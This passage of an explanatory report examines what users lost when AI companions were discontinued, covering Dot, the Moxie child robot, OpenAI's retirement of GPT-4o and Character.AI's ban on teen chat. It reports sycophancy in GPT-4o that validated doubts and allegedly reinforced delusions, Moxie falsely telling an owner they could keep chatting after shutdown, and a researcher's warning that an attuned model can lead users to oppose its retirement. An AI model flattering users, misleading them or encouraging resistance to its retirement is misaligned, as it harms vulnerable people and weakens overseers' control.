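This is a serious problem if personality matters more to identity than memory does, as the research behind De Freitas and colleagues' Replika study suggests. A new companion could pass every recall test and still seem like someone else. *When AI Companions Disappear* found that copying histories and personas did not ensure that users got the same companion back. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots, one user said that a character recreated on another service "would not feel like the same companion I had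 known".

Hepp disagreed, at least about Sam. "She really has picked up where we left off," he told Insider. His judgement deserves some weight, because he knew Sam's manner better than anyone else. Sam's own agreement would deserve much less, because the new model was working from a story Hepp had written in which it was Sam. There is also no obvious outside test, since a researcher could check whether two companions give similar answers, but the user would still have to decide how similar they need to be.

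A rebuilt companion also depends on a new company. Chai, one of the apps Soulmate users moved to, later tested showing users only the last 14 days of their chat history, according to Do and colleagues. Users objected that they went back to older conversations to resume them. Anyone who had moved a companion from Replika to Soulmate to Chai could have faced a third disruption there. Keeping a private copy of the text protects against some of this, and users tried the same approach again when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

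### Dot, 2025

Soulmate's owner could have given users more notice, as another small companion app did when it closed two years later. Sam Whitmore and Jason Yuan launched Dot in 2024 as an AI "friend and companion". On 5 September 2025 their company, New Computer, announced that Dot would keep running until 5 October so users could download their data, according to Perez and Zeff (2025), in *Personalized AI companion app Dot is shutting down*. That gave them 30 days, about four times as long as Soulmate's users had.

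According to the blog of the marketing software company Vaizle, users could request their data through the app's settings, and Dot's maker had disabled new subscriptions. Apple's listing dated the data request feature to 12 August, more than three weeks before the announcement. The founders said they were closing Dot because their visions for it had diverged.

Dot was probably small too. Its makers spoke of helping "hundreds of thousands" of people, but Vaizle cites an outside estimate of about 24,500 downloads on Apple devices, and there was no Android version. The company still offered an export, which makes it harder to excuse Soulmate just because it was small.

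Dot's users could download their conversations, so they didn't have to copy them. Someone who wanted Dot back would still have had to turn the file into a persona, find a service that could use it and get used to another model's manner. The file may have been enough for someone who only wanted to reread the conversations.

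## Moxie, 2024: a child's robot that depended on its maker's servers

Unlike Soulmate and Dot, which were only apps, Moxie was a robot that parents bought and kept at home. But it too stopped talking when its maker ran out of money.

Moxie was a 15-inch robot with a blue body and an animated face. Embodied, the Californian company that made it, announced it in 2020 at $1,500, plus $60 a month after the first year, according to The Verge's *Moxie is a $1,500 robot for kids*. By 2024 the price had fallen to $799. Embodied sold it for children aged 5 to 10, particularly those with "special social and emotional needs", according to Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*. Parents of autistic children were among the buyers.

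### What Moxie was for, and where it ran

Embodied's paper, *Social and Emotional Skills Training with Embodied Moxie* (2020), describes a companion that helps children develop socially, emotionally and cognitively through play. Children went through "missions" with Moxie, played games and talked about their feelings. Longreads (2026), introducing a report by Sara Harrison for MIT Technology Review, says research suggests that such robots can help autistic children practise social skills. Harrison also asks whether the approach works. Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* argues that no child should learn social interaction from a language model, least of all a child with special needs, an objection that would apply even if Embodied had stayed in business.

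Moxie processed camera images on board, and raw video never left the robot, according to Embodied's paper. But it needed outside servers to hold a conversation. Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* reports that the robot sent a recording of the child's voice to Google's cloud, got a transcript back, and then tried to come up with an answer. It also reports that OpenAI's technology drove the conversation. A reply about a bad day at school could therefore involve three companies and cost money to produce.

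Embodied told buyers in its *Moxie Subscription Plan* that conversation and personalisation needed cloud services with "ongoing costs of operation", and that with a subscription "you're completely covered!" That was true only as long as Embodied could pay those costs. In its *Moxie Rent Love Buy Program*, Embodied also promised that a child who received a new robot could continue "right where they left off" if the parents had saved a recovery key. The key presumably unlocked records that Embodied held, so it would be useless once the company deleted them.

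### The closing

In early December 2024, Embodied emailed its customers to say that it was closing. A lead investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute, and the company hadn't found a replacement in time. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* warned that Moxie would probably stop working "within days", though the company didn't know the exact date. Support, repairs and the parents' app would end too.

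Embodied offered no refunds. If it sold the company or its assets, it would try to give refunds first to people who had bought a Moxie in the last 30 days, since some had bought one as a Christmas present. Families paying in instalments would have to talk to their lender. Embodied added that its terms let it end the service without notice, and that it was giving notice "as a courtesy".

The risk was already visible when Moxie launched. In 2020, Ackerman pointed out in *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* that several makers of home robots had shut down.

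Embodied's servers kept running until 30 January 2025, according to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* That gave families about eight weeks, far more than Soulmate's users had, but unlike those users, they didn't know the shutdown date in advance and couldn't plan around it. A family that said goodbye to Moxie in December may have found it still working the next morning.

Parents posted videos of their children crying. In one TikTok video, described in Harrison's report and quoted by Longreads, a child wailed, "I don't want her to leave." One parent wrote, "My autistic child is devastated and I'm pissed." These are anecdotes, and there may be fewer of them than the press coverage suggests. Eight months after the announcement, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, searched TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Of the 280 results, only 11 were separate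 videos directly about the shutdown. Some videos may have disappeared by then, and most parents don't film a child in tears. Moxie had reached tens of thousands of American families, and nobody knows how a typical child among them reacted.

Yang and colleagues then showed four of the clips to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible for the children's suffering. Participants named the company most often, but many also blamed the parents. They split almost evenly on whether the service should have to continue after a closure, and a substantial group was unsure. One participant thought it "insane" that Embodied had built a robot that would more or less simulate death. Others asked who would pay for a bankrupt company's servers, or thought that a child so attached to a robot needed human friends more than a working Moxie. The survey shows how strangers judged the case after watching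 four minutes of sad video, but it doesn't measure how much the closure harmed the children.

### Explaining the ending to a child

Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the company's closing to their children "in an age-appropriate way". It was written as if from the Global Robotics Laboratory (G.R.L.), a fictional lab in the make-believe around Moxie. Embodied's *Privacy policy* identifies the G.R.L. as the company's website for children.

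This approach has some merit, since a five-year-old may know the laboratory from playing with Moxie and has never heard of a funding round. But the laboratory wasn't the real author, and a child might ask why a laboratory that looks after robots can't fix this one. The true explanation is hardly more complicated. Moxie talks with the help of computers far away, and the company that pays for them has no money left.

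An earlier home robot, Jibo, gave its owners almost exactly that explanation. In March 2019, its makers had it announce that "the servers out there that let me do what I do" would soon be turned off. It then told owners it had enjoyed their time together and performed a last dance, as *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) recounts. At least one child understood that money was the cause. *Goodnight, Sweet Bot* quotes a farewell letter to Jibo from Maddy, an owner's eight-year-old granddaughter: "If I had enough money you and your company would be saved."

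Moxie's own answers were less reliable. An owner named Heather asked it on TikTok whether she should keep it on her shelf after the shutdown. Moxie said yes, because "that way we can keep chatting and have fun together", according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*. This was false. Embodied had already told customers that Moxie would lose all its interactive functions, but had apparently not put this in the robot's instructions. Futurism's *Blue Screen* (2025) describes a video in which another AI toy, apparently about to fail, told a crying child that it would "always remember the happy times".

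Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) studied Embodied's public messages and owners' online reactions in *Rip Moxie*. They found no structured process for ending the relationship with the robot, which left parents to handle the technology, explain what was happening and help the child with their feelings.

How much a child can understand depends partly on age, and Moxie's users were at very different stages. Earlier research reviewed in *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) found that children of three to five often treat robots as alive. Between seven and ten, they usually know that a robot is a machine but may still feel it has a personality. A nine-year-old might therefore accept that a company has switched off its computers, while a five-year-old might want to know whether Moxie is frightened.

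Zhao and McEwen's own study followed up families who had hosted a reading robot in 2021, when their children were three to six. Four years later, 18 of the 19 families they interviewed still had the robot. The children had outgrown its lessons, but some families kept it charged, used it to play music, or passed it on with a small ceremony. So a robot's role can end without the child having to lose the robot. But these families chose when that role ended, and their robots still worked, so we can learn little from the study about children whose robots suddenly stop working.

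Yang and colleagues write that the trauma of losing a companion is "profoundly more severe for children" than for adults, but they surveyed only adults, so their data can't support that comparison. Shah and Murphy-Reuter's *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (2026) describes the data on children who form relationships with AI as scarce. There is even less data on what happens when those relationships end.

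### OpenMoxie

Embodied told owners in its closing notice that Moxie's cloud services "cannot be replicated locally". Later that December, a group of its former technical staff announced that they were trying to replicate them locally. Before the servers closed, Embodied released the result, OpenMoxie, which lets a computer in the family's home replace Embodied's servers.

Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* and DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project that was still online in May 2026, set out what an owner has to do:

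1. Install version 24.10.803 of the robot's software. Owners had to do this before Embodied's servers closed, and it could take an hour.
2. Find a computer on the same wireless network as the robot. A PC, a Mac or a Raspberry Pi 5 (a small, cheap computer) will do.
3. Install Docker, a program for running ready-packaged software, then save a settings file and type two commands into a terminal window.
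4. Open an account with OpenAI and buy credits, which pay for turning the child's speech into text and for generating replies.
5. Finish the setup on a web page that the home computer provides, and connect the robot.

The December announcement, which OSnews reproduces, described running Moxie "without the need for ongoing cloud connectivity". The software in DeSciL's instructions still needs the cloud, because it sends conversations through OpenAI. The owner no longer needs Embodied but does depend on OpenAI, which can change its prices or withdraw a model.

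OpenMoxie restores many of the original activities, including the daily missions, reading and an exercise game. Parents can remove activities their child dislikes and write their own simple conversations. Some newer activities, such as Story Maker, are missing, and so is the parents' app. The child's history with Moxie is probably gone, since the home server creates its own database and Embodied had said it would delete personal data when it dissolved. Embodied offered no technical support and made owners responsible for using the software lawfully.

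Nobody seems to have counted how many owners got it working. Any robot left switched off that winter would have missed the update, and Six Degrees of Robotics thinks many owners may have missed it. On a forum for robot owners, *Tips for purchasing a Moxie robot from the M3GAN 2.0 movie* warns that a second-hand Moxie without the update "might be a brick". Yang and colleagues say that the technical barriers excluded most families. They didn't measure this, but it is plausible, because few parents have any reason to know what Docker is. A parent who already uses it might finish the setup in an evening.

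### Moxie in 2026

An easier way to get a Moxie working again appeared after Kush Taneja started Moxie Robots, Inc. in 2025 and acquired the rights to the robot. By March 2026, the company was gradually reactivating old Moxies through a phone app, for $39 a month or $348 a year, and selling leftover new ones for $499. The service works with robot software from September 2022 or later, and the company estimates that only about 5% of robots are too out of date. Some robots that missed the OpenMoxie update may therefore work again.

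However, they won't know the child, because Embodied's data did not pass to the new company. The company tells returning families that Moxie "will NOT remember your child or the conversations from the past." The lack of a transfer protects the children's privacy, and the statement is unusually plain for one about a companion's memory. The company is less careful elsewhere on the same page, where it describes the robot and its video-call version as having the "same soul, same memory" and promises that Moxie "remembers everything across both". In another answer, it admits that it is still working out what Moxie should remember and forget, which it calls "a really difficult problem".

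A child who gets Moxie back has a robot with the same body and name but a new memory and probably a different manner. The new service also depends on an internet connection and a company that stays solvent. Jibo's history is a reason for caution, since the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck later wrote a blog post titled "Jibo is dead (again)".

A robot that needs no servers can still wear out. Sony's first Aibo, a robot dog, could run without its maker's servers, so a working dog kept working after Sony stopped supporting it, which gave owners more time with it. But they could no longer send a broken one to Sony for repair, and Zhao and McEwen mention that some owners in Japan held funerals for theirs. The funerals let them mourn openly, which Replika's users often felt unable to do. Moxie's owners may also see their robots slowly wear out, even if the new company thrives. Many have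 reported ageing batteries, which Moxie Robots says nobody can replace. The company's first suggestion is to keep the robot plugged in all the time.

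## GPT-4o, 2025 to 2026: a general assistant that people had made a companion

Unlike Moxie, which Embodied built to be a companion, GPT-4o was built by OpenAI as the model behind ChatGPT, a general assistant. Some users turned it into companions with names like Rui, Hugh and Barry. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Only the original ChatGPT model may have been the default for longer.

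When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users kept their saved memories and old conversations. This case therefore comes closer than the earlier ones to showing what people lose when only the underlying model changes.

### August 2025: removed without notice, then restored

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Each account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5, and old GPT-4o conversations then opened in GPT-5. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that "there's no deprecation period at all." OpenAI wanted to simplify a confusing menu of models. During the launch an employee had GPT-5 write a "eulogy" for the old ones, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI backtracks on plan to mothball old AI models after user outcry*, so the company doesn't seem to have expected anyone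 to mourn them.

Users protested on Reddit and on X, where they used the hashtag #keep4o. About a day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and OpenAI "will watch usage to determine how long to support it." Futurism's *Selling Shovels* reports that one user saw how little this promised and asked him to offer the model "for as long as possible."

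On 12 August Altman announced that GPT-4o was back for all paying users. He added, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice."

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that not keeping GPT-4o for at least an interim period "was a miss" and that users' "level of attachment" had surprised him (TechBriefly (2025)). In an interview published as *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, he also said OpenAI would not remove it again without advance notice. He said OpenAI would want to tell people when and how a removal would happen, "just like we do in the API and on our enterprise plans." The comparison matters because OpenAI publishes notice periods for the API, the programming interface through which developers use its models in their own software.

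### Choosing GPT-4o without always getting it

Paying users could select GPT-4o again, but it didn't always answer them. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced a router that could send sensitive conversations to a different model from the one the user had picked. Turley confirmed on 27 September that the switch could happen mid-chat. For someone with a companion, these were probably the conversations that mattered most, such as a widow talking about her husband.

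The movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) goes further and claims, citing the movement's own analysis, that the router also reacted to ordinary personal or in-character messages. When Wu sorted the #keep4o posts by main subject, about 8% concerned routing, filters and other changes to the model's behaviour while it was still in service.

According to the press release, Altman said in a livestream on 29 October that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o". This wasn't a promise, because plans can change within a month. According to the note-taking service Coconote's automated summary of an autumn livestream, OpenAI also said it did not intend to retire favoured models without superior replacements. If the summary is accurate, users may have felt reassured even though OpenAI could still decide what counted as superior.

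### Did fifteen days keep the promise?

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It gave two main reasons: it had built what people liked about GPT-4o into newer models, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI said that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. It also promised that "we'll always be clear about what's changing and when", but did not say how much notice it would give.

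Users therefore got fifteen days' notice. OpenAI's developer pages list the notice it gave elsewhere. Developers could use dated snapshots of GPT-4o, which do not change, or chatgpt-4o-latest, which was updated to match the version in ChatGPT.

| Form of GPT-4o | Notice given | End of access | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first removal | None | 7 August 2025 | None |
| ChatGPT, second removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
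| API, chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| API, snapshot of May 2024 | By email in 2026 | 23 October 2026 | About 6 months |
| API, snapshots of August and November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

The dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a later OpenAI list of upcoming shutdowns, and the email reproduced in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, their own configured versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April 2026.

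ChatGPT users had fifteen days' notice, which is more than they had in August but hard to call plenty. OpenAI's current API policy offers at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants. It says preview models may get "much shorter notice", such as two weeks, which is one day less than ChatGPT users had. It advises developers not to build critical products on preview models unless they can move quickly. The notice was also not "just like" the API's, since developers using nearly the same model had three months.

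OpenAI could reply, with some justification, that people who chat don't have to rewrite and test software, and that the events of August were a warning. But Altman made his promise to these users after seeing how they had reacted to a sudden loss, and OpenAI noted in its January announcement that some had "needed more time to transition". Dot, a far smaller service, gave its users 30 days.

"Plenty" was also a poor word to rely on because it didn't commit OpenAI to a specific notice period. But a specific period helps only if the company keeps to it. OpenAI is giving three months' notice for the last GPT-4o snapshots, although on the same page it promises at least six months for generally available models. It may be relying on the policy's exception for safety and compliance, or classing the snapshots differently, but it doesn't explain the gap on that page.

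### How many people is 0.1%?

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users when GPT-4o was retired, according to *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup* in Sources, the journalist Alex Heath's newsletter. If 0.1% of them chose GPT-4o, that would be about 800,000 people, more than three times the number of paying users the companion app Replika had in early 2023. Soulmate, another companion app, had only a few thousand active users when it closed.

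The estimate is rough because OpenAI counted people who chose the model each day, while Heath multiplied that share by the number who used ChatGPT each week. If OpenAI took its percentage from daily users, of whom there are fewer, the true daily figure is lower. But most days' counts would leave out people who talked to GPT-4o only at weekends. Nobody outside OpenAI can be much more precise than "hundreds of thousands".

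Heath describes them all as "going through a breakup", which goes too far, since many used GPT-4o for stories, marketing copy or other work. The protesters objected to the 0.1% figure because most of the people in the denominator had free accounts and could not select GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for instance, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. A company may still reasonably decline to run an old model for 2% of its customers. But the share is mostly useful to OpenAI for judging what the model costs relative to its use. How much distress a withdrawal might cause depends on the number of people and how attached they are.

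### Lost work and lost relationships

Within days, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguished two complaints in the protest. Some people had lost a tool they worked with, and others had lost someone they felt they knew.

Lai measured how often each complaint appeared in 1,482 English posts that carried the #keep4o hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read the posts and found that about 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% expressed dependence on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% expressed both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the researchers' categories.

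A creative professional among the posters called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Users like this one had spent months learning how to get good results from one model. With enough time, they could test a replacement and adjust their methods, and many could keep using GPT-4o through the API.

Time would have helped the other group less. One user, who believed the persona could not survive in another model, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another regretted not getting to say goodbye to Hugh. The fifteen days in 2026 at least gave users time to say goodbye, which the August removal had not.

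The two kinds of loss often overlapped. The same professional described GPT-4o as a partner in the business, which could mean a tool or a colleague. In Wu's larger study, 63% of the posts in favour of keeping GPT-4o for its personalised help or a shared working history also mentioned trust or the relationship.

Wu collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts on X from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding replies. About 40% of those with interpretable text gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing a change to it. Many gave two, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

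| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and the continuity of a relationship | 37% |
| The model's manner and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public value and ethics | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared working history | 11% |

Among people who made demands, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, 42% asked for access to GPT-4o, and 1% asked for compensation or similar redress.

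These figures are provisional. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked its sorting only for reasons, not demands, using 200 posts and one human coder. For the main reasons, the coder's agreement with the majority of five models was between 0.52 and 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is enough to show that no single reason dominated, but not to rank reasons a point or two apart.

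Emotional attachment also seems to vary by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared 150 posts from the first withdrawal and found attachment in 78% of those in Japanese and 38% of those in English. Many of the English posts were jokes or hard to classify. The sample was small, with about 75 posts in each language, and the gap may reflect which communities the posts came from as much as any cultural difference.

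The grief was clearest among people who already regarded ChatGPT as a partner. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for such users, quotes one who wrote, "I am grieving because they are nothing like themselves on GPT-5." In 22% of their discussions about models, members also reported that a companion's personality drifted while the model's name stayed the same. Some of the drift was probably real, since OpenAI repeatedly updated GPT-4o, but it's impossible to tell from the posts how much.

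### Were the newer models colder?

Protesters often called GPT-4o's successors cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this by assessing several generations of GPT models, and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. If that is right, the users were wrong about empathy as the researchers measured it, but they may still have lost something. A reply can be just as kind but have a different rhythm and different jokes, and someone who has talked to one model every night for a year will notice. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, users saw a companion as less like its old self even when the imagined update only improved it.

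The way OpenAI made the change also mattered. Lai found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to use the language of rights (28% against 15%). The figure was 52% among posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of them. Talk of grief and friendship did not rise in the same way. People seem to have resented having no say in the change, separately from losing GPT-4o.

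The movement's press release greatly overstates what the study found. It says the study establishes a "neurological" bereavement comparable to human loss and calls the protest mathematically predictable. Lai analysed the wording of posts and took no brain measurements. Every post in the sample was already part of the discussion around the protest, so the results also can't show what made people join it.

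### The alleged instruction to reassure users

In the weeks before GPT-4o's retirement, a screenshot circulated of what appeared to be an instruction to the model about its withdrawal. The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine’s Day* reproduces it. According to the text, GPT-4o will be deprecated on 13 February, some users may be distressed, and the model must respond calmly and supportively if they bring this up. If a user asks what it is like to use another model, GPT-4o should present the move as "positive, safe, and beneficial" and guide the person towards confidence in the newer models.

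Nobody has authenticated this text. It came from a Reddit user who said they had it from a credible source but began their criticism with "If true". OpenAI has apparently never confirmed it. The press release later presented the instruction as fact without adding proof. Other users said GPT-4o had told them things like "it's not over", which is consistent with such an instruction but also with a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

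The evidence would be stronger if many people had independently extracted the same wording in fresh conversations before 13 February. Even then, some caution would be needed, because a model asked for its hidden instructions can invent them.

If the text is genuine, part of it is defensible. Giving a model its real retirement date allows it to answer truthfully, which Moxie could not do when it told an owner that they could keep chatting after the shutdown. Asking it to be calm with upset people is also sensible. But the instruction to describe the change as beneficial is a problem, because GPT-4o could not determine whether a particular user would be better off, and the user might mistake the company's sales message for a companion's honest opinion.

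### The safety case and the users' reply

OpenAI's January announcement gave no safety reason for retiring GPT-4o. The serious safety case for retiring it comes from OpenAI's other documents, lawsuits and critics.

GPT-4o tended towards sycophancy, pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice. An update on 25 April 2025 made this so much worse that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the updated model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Even with the update reversed, GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when it was retired, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026). OpenAI had also acknowledged, in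 a post that Willison quotes, that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

By February 2026 OpenAI faced 13 consolidated lawsuits. They include allegations that GPT-4o isolated users, reinforced their delusions and, in the worst cases, encouraged people who were actively suicidal. Several accuse the company of wrongful death (Harrison Dupré, 2026). No court has yet decided these claims. To establish responsibility for a death, a court would have to consider what the model wrote, what OpenAI knew, and what else was happening in the person's life.

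Newer models may also respond better to people in crisis. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that an October update to the default model, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses to distress by 65 to 80%. OpenAI defined "satisfactory" and measured the result itself. Still, even half that improvement would be a good reason not to leave vulnerable people with an older model.

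Some critics treated the protest as evidence against the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* summarises one researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its retirement. According to Wu, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote in a post he later deleted, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." But people also campaign to save libraries and bus routes. A protest shows that people value something, but it can't by itself show whether that thing was good for them.

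The users' best reply is that GPT-4o helped some people a great deal. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, said it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later encouraged him to repair his relationship with his parents. His account and the claims in the lawsuits can both be true, because the same warm and agreeable manner could comfort one person and confirm another's delusion. We can't tell from these accounts which happened more often.

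The movement tried to fill that gap with its own survey of 604 people. It reports that 75% of users had more human contact because of GPT-4o and only 1% had worse social lives. Among those who used it as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapist approved and none said their therapist disapproved. The survey shows that many supporters felt they had benefited, but it can't establish that GPT-4o was safe, because the movement ran it while campaigning to save the model and the people GPT-4o had harmed most were unlikely to take part. The press release also compares the improvement in users' lives to the effect of antidepressants, but a survey without a comparison group can't support that claim.

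Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, distinguished attachment from dependency. She told Heath's podcast that the blanket assumption that attachment to AI is harmful reflected "a very privileged position", usually that of people with plenty of friends. The protesters also argued that OpenAI had encouraged the bond, pointing to Altman's post of the word "her" at the 2024 launch, which they took as an invitation to companionship. This history strengthens the users' claim to have the model retired carefully, though it doesn't make the model any safer.

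On the evidence, OpenAI had good reason to retire GPT-4o. It is less clear that the danger justified giving only two weeks' notice, since OpenAI had let paying customers use the model for six months after first removing it. One could defend that slow approach of no longer offering the model by default, routing the most sensitive conversations elsewhere, and ending access once few people remained, on safety grounds. Sudden removal can hurt someone who relies on a model for support, as Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, pointed out in August. But the same argument favours a longer final notice, with help for those who need it.

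### What remained in the API, and what users rebuilt

Developers kept API access to dated snapshots of GPT-4o after ChatGPT users lost the model, though news reports disagree about this. A VentureBeat headline announced that API access would end in February 2026, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* repeats this, but OpenAI's own pages show that only chatgpt-4o-latest ended then. OpenAI's January announcement said there were no changes to the API "at this time", and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* told users that the retired models would remain there. The last two snapshots are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, eleven months after GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT.

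But VentureBeat's headline was more accurate for companion users than it looks. The newest dated snapshot is from November 2024, and OpenAI kept changing the version in ChatGPT after that. In March 2025 it said it planned to bring the later improvements to a dated model, but Wu found in August 2026 that it had not. So someone who rebuilt Rui through the API after February got an earlier GPT-4o than the one they had last talked to. It might have sounded right to them, especially if they had known Rui since 2024, but the matching name didn't guarantee that it would.

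Some protesters still discussed using GPT-4o through the API, according to Wu. The API supplies only the model, so anyone who did this also had to provide the persona, the memories and an app, and pay for each message.

Other users switched to another company's chatbot. Brandie, a 49-year-old teacher in Texas, moved the memories of her companion Daniel to Claude, where she already had a chatbot named Theo. She cancelled her $20 ChatGPT subscription and paid $130 for Anthropic's most expensive plan. According to Heath's newsletter, she thought she had reached acceptance, which may mean that she had found Daniel again or that she no longer expected to.

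Few of the protesters seem to have been interested in moving elsewhere. Only 2% of the posts Wu classified were mainly about alternatives, and Lai also found little talk of migration. Those who believed that GPT-4o itself was their companion could not take it with them, because OpenAI had never released the weights publicly.

For this reason, the movement demanded that OpenAI publish the model's weights. With the weights and enough computing power, users could have kept the model's manner for as long as they liked. They could also have run OpenAI's most sycophantic model without the router or later safety work, and OpenAI could never have recalled it. OpenAI had not met the demand by the movement's deadline of 12 February, and it retired GPT-4o the next day.

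## Character.AI, 2025 to 2026: teenagers removed, then the platform sold in bankruptcy

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from everyone who used it in ChatGPT, whereas Character.AI, in late 2025, kept its characters running and only stopped people under 18 from chatting freely with them. Less than a year later, the company was bankrupt and put the whole platform up for sale, including its users' conversations.

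Character.AI users create characters with distinct personalities and publish them for other people to talk to, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Thousands of people may talk to the same character, so each user's own chat history is largely what makes it their companion. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports that these chats can go on for weeks or months and that the company stores every exchange on its servers.

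### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end "open-ended" chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit over the following weeks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Teenagers therefore had up to 27 days' notice, almost as much as Dot's users had and more than OpenAI later gave GPT-4o's users.

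Neither of those companies had limited people's time with a companion before ending it. A shrinking limit might help a teenager get used to spending the evening differently, though it might also make the last weeks miserable. The starting limit was fairly loose, since users spend about two hours a day on the platform, according to company filings that KQED cites in *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* If teenagers used it about as much as everyone else, many would not have noticed the limit until it began to fall.

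Character.AI said it would let teenagers create videos, stories and streams with characters instead of chatting with them. A 15-year-old could still put a favourite character in a story but couldn't tell it about a bad day and get an answer. The character still existed, and adults could keep talking to it, but it was no longer available to teenagers for chat.

The company said it was responding partly to regulators, who had asked what teenagers might encounter in its chats. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how the chatbots of seven companies affected children. Character.AI also faced several lawsuits. In late 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide at 14, accused the platform of abusing her son sexually and emotionally. Two families in Texas alleged that it had psychologically abused children aged 11 and 17, and that a chatbot had encouraged one of the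 children to self-harm.

### Weighing the protection against the distress

Some of the best evidence for the ban comes from journalists who investigated the platform. According to Nolan, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had logged more than 3,000 conversations. It kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. The BBC had earlier found bots impersonating two dead British teenagers. These reports show that a child could encounter such chatbots, but not how many children did or how many were harmed.

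Character.AI settled the lawsuits in 2026 for an undisclosed amount, Harrison Dupré reports, so no court decided whether its chatbots had contributed to the deaths.

There is much less evidence about how teenagers reacted to the ban. *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a co-author, describes a rush of forum posts full of "panic and grief" from young users who felt they were losing the one companion that listened to them. It cites no study or count of posts. Its account fits what researchers found among adults after other discontinuations, but like much of that research, it relies on forums, which attract the most upset users.

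People also disagree about what such posts mean. Frances and his co-author find them revealing and praise the ban as "a bold move", presumably because they think a child who panics over losing a chatbot had become too dependent on it. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step" but criticised the company for not addressing the possible psychological impact of "suddenly disabling access" for young people who had become emotionally dependent. Her criticism is somewhat more credible because she had nothing to gain from keeping teenagers on the platform.

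The ban still seems justified. The alleged harms include deaths, and the company had failed to keep characters like the Epstein bot away from users who said they were children. Distress at losing a companion matters, but it is a reason to end the chats carefully, not to continue them. Teenagers who feel that nobody else listens are among those the ban most needs to protect, but they also need someone to take the companion's place, which a tool for making videos won't do. Character.AI later held risk scores for users it had flagged. If it was already scoring them in 2025, it could have used the scores to offer extra help to the teenagers most likely to need it.

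The age limit would also have made the effects unusually easy to study. Researchers could have compared users who were just under 18 on 25 November with those who had just turned 18, since the groups would have been very similar except that only the younger one lost its chats. Researchers would have needed the company's cooperation and a good way to verify users' ages.

### How a court-supervised sale works

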